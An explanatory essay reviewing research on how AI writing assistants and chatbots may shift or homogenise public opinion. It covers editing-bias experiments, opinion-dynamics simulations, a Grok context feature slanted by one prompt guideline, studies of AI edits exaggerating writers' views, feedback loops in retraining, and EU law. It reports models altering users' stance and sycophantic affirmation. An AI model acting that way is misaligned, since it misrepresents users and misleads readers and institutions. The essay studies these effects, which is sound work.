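Convergence in language is poor evidence of convergence in opinion. In one study, when a model polished people's posts, articles and essays, the writers' political affiliation became harder to predict from the text. Their politics had not changed, but anyone who used the polished texts to measure political diversity would have concluded that it had fallen. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) similarly describes Sourati and others' analysis of 880,000 texts as showing that style converged while the core content stayed the same.

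Suppose 60 parents write to a school in favour of uniforms and 40 write against them, and all of them ask a chatbot to improve their letters. The letters may become similar in vocabulary, structure and tone, but the split is still 60–40. If some parents ask the chatbot to write the whole letter and send it without much thought, even the arguments may not be theirs. The school could then misjudge what parents think, which would affect public debate even if no parent's private opinion had changed. Some of those parents might come to believe what they sent, as the experiments with biased writing assistants suggest, but nobody could tell that from the letters alone.

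Some word choices do reflect opinions. Sourati and colleagues describe research on US Senate speeches about abortion, which found that Democrats emphasised fairness and rights while Republicans emphasised purity and sexual morality. If everyone began to use one side's terms, that would be better evidence of a change in opinion than the spread of "delve", but researchers would still need to ask people what they believed.

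Surveys that repeat the same questions over many years, such as the General Social Survey and the World Values Survey, are a better source. Researchers could check whether the spread of answers has fallen since 2022, but other events also change opinion. A stronger design would follow the same people over time and record their chatbot use. If chatbots were responsible, users' views should move towards the positions that chatbots take, and move most on the subjects users ask chatbots about. Face-to-face interviews would be better, since online participants can have a chatbot answer for them.

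Surveys would need to be large to detect convergence. Suppose the 15% of Americans who get news from chatbots at least sometimes each moved a fifth of the way towards the average view, and everyone else did not change their views. The standard deviation of opinion would fall by 2.7%. If opinions follow a bell curve, two surveys would need about 10,000 people each to have an 80% chance of detecting that change.

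Researchers could use the excess-word method to find out whether "perhaps" and "may" are becoming rarer in published writing. But a model editing a text may cut a hedge even though the author is just as doubtful, so researchers would also have to ask people in surveys how sure they are.

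## Simulations of how a shared bias spreads through a population

A chatbot could affect people who never use it if its users pass on what they picked up from it. Experiments that study users separately can't measure this, so most of the evidence comes from mathematical models and simulations. Tsirtsis and colleagues combined these with tests of how real language models change the posts that people ask them to improve.

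### Posts that change when a model improves them

Nine models from the Llama, GPT, Gemma, Ministral and Qwen families received short texts that people had written on 13 contested topics. The models had to improve existing posts or turn single-sentence arguments into posts while keeping the user's voice and meaning. Five classifiers then scored each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour).

All the models shifted opinions in a consistent direction on at least some topics. Gemma 3 12B moved posts significantly on all six topics in the Twitter data. It made them more favourable to everything except atheism. The main results leave out posts that ended up on the opposite side, because a user would probably not publish those. But such reversals were often frequent and lopsided:

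| Model and topic | Against → in favour | In favour → against |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B, feminism | 61% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, feminism | 19% | 0.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B, atheism | 1% | 19% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, school uniforms | 14% | 4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, school uniforms | 4% | 4% |

The classifiers agreed with human labels on 93% of the texts about uniforms and 82% of those about feminism, so a reversal rate of 4% may be entirely classification error. Error that favours one side is harder to rule out, because models tend to remove sarcasm and hostility, and a classifier could mistake politeness for support. That might be why Gemma appeared to make posts more favourable to both Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump. When the researchers told Gemma to hold conservative or liberal views, the scores moved in the expected directions, so they do reflect politics, though tone could also affect them.

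A model's stated opinions are a poor guide to how it edits. Across models and topics, the correlation between the two was 0.41, so stated opinions account for about 17% of the variation in editing bias. For example, the models wrote favourable statements about atheism but shifted posts against it when editing. An audit of stated opinions could therefore miss much of this bias. The study included only post-trained models, with no base models for comparison, so it can't show whether preference tuning caused the shifts.

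### The Friedkin–Johnsen model

Tsirtsis and colleagues extended Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen's 1990 model to work out what happens when people read one another's edited posts. *Countering Election Sway* (2025) cites a source that describes the 1990 model as the only one of its kind that researchers have tested in a sustained series of experiments with people.

Each person starts with an opinion between 0 and 1 and repeatedly averages it with the opinions of the people they follow:

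$$x_i(t+1) = \lambda_i\, x_i(0) + (1-\lambda_i)\sum_j W_{ij}\, x_j(t)$$

Here $x_i(0)$ is person $i$'s initial opinion, and $W_{ij}$ is the share of $i$'s attention that goes to person $j$. The stubbornness $\lambda_i$ is the weight $i$ gives their initial opinion at every step. Suppose someone with a stubbornness of 0.3 starts at 0.2 and follows people who average 0.6. Their next opinion is 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.48.

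In the AI step, the followers of person $j$ see $m x_j + (1-m)\nu$ instead of $x_j$, which applies the pull towards a neutral point $\nu$ introduced earlier. A smaller $m$ means a stronger pull. Tsirtsis and colleagues compare the AI to an invisible neighbour who influences everybody and whose own opinion never changes.

The average is easy to calculate if everyone is equally stubborn and has as much influence on others as others have on them. It then settles where

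$$\bar x = \lambda\, \bar x(0) + (1-\lambda)\left[m \bar x + (1-m)\nu\right]$$

Solving for the change in the average gives

$$\bar x - \bar x(0) = \frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda + (1-\lambda)(1-m)} \times (1-m)\left(\nu - \bar x(0)\right)$$

The last part is the one-off bias, which is how far the average would move if the AI edited everyone's initial opinion once. The fraction in front is the amplification factor.

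If a population has an average opinion of 0.5 and a stubbornness of 0.3, and the AI has $m = 0.8$ and a neutral point of 0.7, the one-off bias is 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.04. The amplification factor is 0.7/0.44, or about 1.59, so the average eventually rises by about 0.064.

The average rises over several rounds. It moves by only 0.028 in the first, because people still give 30% weight to their initial opinions. In the next round, they write posts that already reflect this shift, and the AI edits those posts too. The total rise reaches 0.044 after two rounds and 0.052 after three.

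The bias grows only when $m(1-\lambda)$ is greater than $\lambda$. With $m = 0.8$, this means a stubbornness below 0.44. In more stubborn populations, the lasting shift is smaller than the one-off bias:

| Stubbornness | Amplification factor | Lasting shift |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.21 | 0.129 |
| 0.3 | 1.59 | 0.064 |
| 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.033 |
| 0.7 | 0.39 | 0.016 |

### Simulations on real networks

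Tsirtsis and colleagues then dropped some of these simplifications. They used the actual connections between about 81,000 Twitter users and replaced the straight-line rule with curves fitted to Gemma's edits. Only some users had the AI edit their posts. The researchers repeated the simulations on parts of Facebook and Google Plus.

The average opinion moved in the direction of the AI's bias, and further when more people used the AI or when people were less stubborn. On abortion, when 60% of users adopted the AI, the lasting shift was up to 8.9 times the one-off bias. In the Twitter and Google Plus simulations, the average opinion settled even though some people's opinions never did.

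The figure of 8.9 is the largest across many combinations of settings, not a typical result. In the simple formula, the amplification factor can't exceed $(1-\lambda)/\lambda$, so reaching 8.9 would require people to give their initial opinions a weight $\lambda$ of about 0.1 or less. The factor is also a ratio, so it can be large even when the shift is small. The researchers chose the stubbornness values instead of measuring them in users. They also assigned initial opinions at random, whereas people on real networks often follow others who agree with them.

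### A slant that came from one instruction

A platform can also create a slant without retraining a model. X's "Explain this post" feature uses Grok to add context to other people's posts. Tsirtsis and colleagues recreated the feature from X's published instructions and applied it to 39 pro-choice and 39 pro-life posts. Grok wrote three claims about each post, five times, for a total of 1,170, and GPT-5.4 judged which side each claim supported.

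For pro-choice posts, 35% of the claims supported the post's view and 10% opposed it. For pro-life posts, more than half supported it and 4% opposed it. After adjusting for repeated claims about the same post, the researchers estimated that Grok was 24 percentage points more likely to support a pro-life post than a pro-choice one, with an uncertainty range of 9 to 38 points.

They then removed X's four guidelines one at a time. Most of the gap came from the guideline to provide "truthful and based insights" that challenge mainstream narratives if necessary. It didn't mention abortion, but adding it to the other three widened the gap by 20 points. Without it, the remaining bias was not statistically significant.

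This slant therefore came from a prompt, not from preference tuning. It is still relevant because the simulated population responds to a bias the same way whatever its origin. A bias from a prompt is easier to remove, if someone outside the company can see the prompt. The posts were from 2016 and covered a single topic, so the result may not apply to the feature as a whole.

### Assumptions that could shrink or reverse the shift

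The straight-line model assumes that people's susceptibility is fixed, that they always use the AI, and that everyone has the same AI with the same neutral point. The table shows how much the last assumption matters. It applies the formula to two groups of equal size that never read each other's posts and start with average opinions of 0.3 and 0.7. Stubbornness is 0.3 throughout, and $m$ is 0.8 except in the last row.

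| What the AI does | First group | Second group | Overall average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Pulls everyone towards 0.7 | 0.43 | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.27 |
| Pulls half of each group towards 0.3 and half towards 0.7 | 0.36 | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| Pulls the first group towards 0.1 and the second towards 0.9 | 0.24 | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Exaggerates everyone's distance from 0.5 by a tenth | 0.24 | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0.52 |

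If rival models lean in opposite directions and people choose between them at random, average opinion no longer shifts, although the two political groups still move closer together. If people choose a model that shares their politics, the groups can move apart. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026) let participants choose between a left-leaning and a right-leaning chatbot. Among liberals, 88.8% chose the left-leaning one, while 64.2% of conservatives chose the right-leaning one.

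But most people don't pick a chatbot by its politics, and Tsirtsis and colleagues found that models from different families had largely similar biases when editing. So competition between companies would cancel little of the shift. Chatbots differ more when people ask them directly about politics. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) found that six companies' systems behaved very differently on contested topics, and that some of the differences depended on the user's stated political identity.

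The best evidence against the assumption of a pull towards one point comes from *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026). The researchers had 1,501 British adults write paragraphs about political proposals, then gave each writer an AI version to edit until it reflected their opinion. Another 10,017 people rated the paragraphs without knowing who or what had written them. The AI versions made writers seem 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident on 100-point scales.

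That is closer to the last row of the table than to the second. The two studies may still be compatible, since a model could exaggerate most people's views and also favour one side of a topic.

Röttger and colleagues think preference tuning is the most likely cause of the distortions, since raters may like answers that seem confident and well informed. They didn't compare base and tuned models, so this is a conjecture, but their attempts to fix the problem support part of it. Telling the models to preserve the writer's stance did not significantly reduce the exaggeration. Using reward models to choose the least distorted of several drafts cut the exaggeration from 7.4 points to 3.4. But writers then preferred the AI's version to their own in only 49% of cases, down from 59%, so a company that tunes its model on users' choices would have little reason to make this correction.

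Writers were also a weak safeguard. They edited the AI's paragraph only 23% of the time, and warnings about distortion did not make them edit more.

A sycophantic model has no fixed neutral point. *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (2026) argues that such models could polarise online debate through affirmation instead of argument.

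The worked example assumes that everyone uses the AI in every round. If only a random 60% of people use it, the lasting shift falls from 0.064 to 0.044, and with 15% it falls to 0.013. The shift also depends on continued use, because everyone in the model stays partly attached to their initial opinion. If the AI stopped editing, the shift would shrink by 30% per round, leaving 0.011 after five rounds.

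Use did stop in the case of LinkedIn's tool for improving posts, which had been one of the main examples of this kind of editing for more than two years. *LinkedIn adds a ‘seems like AI slop’ button* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the company was replacing the tool with a proofreader meant to leave the user's voice alone. *Over 1 million people clicked LinkedIn’s ‘seems like AI slop’ button* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that the new button had passed a million users by late August. If readers ignore posts they recognise as machine-written, the AI's influence shrinks.

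However, readers often can't recognise such posts. When Röttger and colleagues showed paragraphs to 7,996 new readers, the AI's versions moved opinions 1.4 points further towards the writer's side than the human versions did. The difference was 2.9 points for the most distorted paragraphs and not significant for the least distorted. The Friedkin–Johnsen model gives a post the same influence whether a person or an AI wrote it, so it may understate the effect of AI in this respect.

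Tsirtsis and colleagues also ran a version in which susceptibility was not fixed. People became less stubborn as their neighbours' views diverged from their own, and used the AI less as their opinions became stronger. The average opinion still moved in the direction of the AI's bias. It moved further when strong opinions reduced AI use more sharply, and less when disagreement reduced stubbornness more sharply. The simple formula would suggest the opposite in both cases, and the paper doesn't explain the pattern, so this test offers limited reassurance about the assumption of fixed susceptibility.

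The Friedkin–Johnsen model does not include backlash, because people in it only move towards those they follow. *Towards Consensus* (2022) points out that, in reality, exposure to very different opinions may have no effect or may harden a person's view. If people who disagreed with the AI's slant moved away from it, the shift towards it would shrink, and with enough backlash it would reverse.

It is unclear how common backlash is with chatbots. *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026) found that a chatbot with opposing views changed people's opinions more than the other two types tested. The paper suggests that talking to a chatbot feels less socially risky than arguing with a person. Edited posts appear under another person's name, though, so they may not have this advantage.

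### An experiment with people in the network

In *An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies*, Gaubert, Devaux and colleagues (2026) tested a small network that included real people. They filled a 25-position grid with statements about whether red meat causes cancer and heart disease. In each of eight rounds, a new participant at each position read the neighbouring statements, picked one and rewrote it.

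The researchers scored each statement as −1, 0 or 1 and measured the variance of the scores. The variance ended at 0.45 when all the participants were people and at 0.20 when half were copies of Grok. In the mixed network, statements denying the link disappeared.

This fits the idea that a shared model narrows opinion, but Gaubert and colleagues ran each of these two networks only once, so chance could explain the difference. Participants also had to choose the statement that the group would most likely accept, not the one they believed. In networks of only Grok agents, the final variance averaged 0.36 with the same instruction and 0.57 when the agents gave their own opinions. The instruction alone can therefore change the outcome by almost as much as the difference between the human and mixed networks.

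### Models that learn from people who learned from models

Tsirtsis and colleagues keep the AI fixed while opinions change. In practice, companies retrain models on new text and new preferences, both of which may reflect the influence of earlier models. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) proposes that this feedback loop could entrench false beliefs.

In their mathematical model, users try to estimate an unknown quantity, each from their own noisy evidence. The AI combines their beliefs and reports the result, which the users treat as independent evidence even though it includes their own earlier beliefs. Evidence therefore counts again each time it goes round the loop. If there are $N-1$ users, the AI gives each of them a trust of $u$, and each gives the AI a trust of $v$, one trip round the loop multiplies the weight of old evidence by

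$$(N-1)\,u\,v$$

If each recount of a piece of evidence adds 0.5 times the weight of the previous count, its total weight is 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …, or twice the correct weight. People become overconfident but still reach the truth eventually. If the factor is 1.1, the weight of old evidence grows exponentially while new evidence arrives at a steady rate. Early errors then outweigh everything people learn later, and the group becomes certain of a false answer.

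With 100 users, the loop passes this threshold once both kinds of trust exceed 0.1. Because the AI adds up its users' beliefs as if they were separate evidence, almost any trust would seem to be enough with millions of users. If it instead gave each user a weight of $1/(N-1)$, as in an ordinary average, the threshold would be $v = 1$ for any number of users, so people would have to trust the AI's belief more than their own. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that trust tends to shrink as groups grow, and that fact-checking and other independent evidence work against lock-in.

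They also simulated the loop with 100 copies of GPT-4.1 Nano playing users and another playing the authority that the users consulted. The copies discussed four topics from a Reddit debating forum, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. On all four, their opinions converged near one end of the scale.

These simulations are weak evidence about people. *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs* (2026) found that simulated users were influenced mainly by a shared tendency to drift towards one opinion, rather than by their neighbours. Copies of one model might therefore converge even without a feedback loop. The results also depend on the model. In *Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations* (2026), evenly divided groups of Llama agents mostly drifted towards agreement with the statement under discussion, while Gemma agents stayed split between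 the two extremes.

### Evidence from usage data

Qiu and colleagues looked for the loop in WildChat, a year of conversations between 167,062 users and versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They extracted concepts from users' messages, selected the 2.5% most closely related to morality, politics or religion, and measured how varied these were. Over the year, variety fell among GPT-4 users and rose among GPT-3.5 users.

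The researchers also examined three dates when the site switched to a newer version of a model. If the new version had learned from recent users, variety might start to fall faster then. The trend turned downwards at all three dates. Among the most active 1% of users, all six measures of variety showed a decline after updates, but only two of the declines were statistically significant, and the decline in the main measure was not ($p = 0.07$).

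These results measure what people typed, which may not reflect what they believed. Someone who asks ten questions about abortion uses a narrow range of concepts but may be exploring both sides. People may also use a new version for different things because its abilities have changed. The data do not show that the new versions had learned these users' opinions, which the feedback loop would require. Qiu and colleagues call their evidence preliminary, say they are not sure why the drops occurred, and recommend randomised trials.

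### Whether retraining strengthens a bias

The training half of the loop is easier to test. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) gave small models traits such as superstitious optimism, sycophancy or contempt for humanity, then repeatedly trained models on their predecessors' output. With supervised training, the traits usually persisted or faded. When the training texts were documents, the traits grew stronger in only 12 of 270 runs.

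By contrast, when Roe and colleagues used preference tuning (DPO), traits such as superstitious optimism grew stronger over successive rounds, sometimes to an extreme. Each round continued training the previous round's model, with the newest model's answers as the preferred examples and the original model's answers as the rejected ones. When each round started again from the original model, the growth mostly disappeared.

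The risk therefore seems greatest when a company keeps updating the same model on fresh preferences. Starting again from an untuned model would remove much of that risk. The experiment replaced human raters with the assumption that users always prefer the newest model's answers, but real users might object once a trait became obvious.

Other papers suggest more ways to limit the loop. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (2026) proves that, under certain conditions, two models trained on each other's output settle at a single stable point if enough of their training data is real. That point could still be biased. In *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025), dividing the training data among several models helped preserve performance, and the best number of models increased with the number of training rounds.

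Filtering machine-written text out of training data may not stop a shared bias from spreading, because people's own writing changes too. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) argues that companies can remove this text but can't restore the independence of people whom models have already influenced. Values might also become locked in without retraining. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) models assistants that stay aligned with a user's past preferences. In the model, users come to trust such an assistant because it suits them, rely on it more, and change their values less than they otherwise would.

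### What EU law covers

Tsirtsis and colleagues conclude that a slant in edited posts or added context is problematic but legal in the European Union. They examined the AI Act and the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms.

| Rule | What it requires or covers | Why it may not apply |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 53 | Model providers must document training, testing and limitations | It is unclear whether they must test for slanted editing |
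| AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of the largest models must assess and reduce systemic risks | A slant is unlikely to count as a systemic risk |
| AI Act, Annex III | Systems intended to influence elections or voting count as high-risk | Editing tools don't have that stated purpose |
| AI Act, Article 50(4) | Publishers must disclose AI-generated text on matters of public interest | It exempts text under human editorial responsibility, and platforms will rarely count as the publisher |
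| Digital Services Act, Article 34 | Very large platforms must assess risks to civic discourse and elections | Courts may not treat a slant that is neither false nor illegal as such a risk |

Their paper describes the AI Act as not yet in force, but the European Commission has been able to enforce its rules for general-purpose models since August 2026. Enforcement alone would not close the gaps in the table, because they concern what the rules cover. Article 34 looks the most promising, since it names civic discourse and applies regardless of what a company intended.

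Tsirtsis and colleagues also doubt that regulators will enforce the platform rules firmly, because they face political pressure and the platforms have withdrawn from a voluntary commitment to support researchers' access to data. They think the AI Act could apply if researchers showed that design choices like X's guideline influence opinions or votes. Showing this would require a large study of users on a real platform, and researchers would probably need the platform's cooperation to run it.
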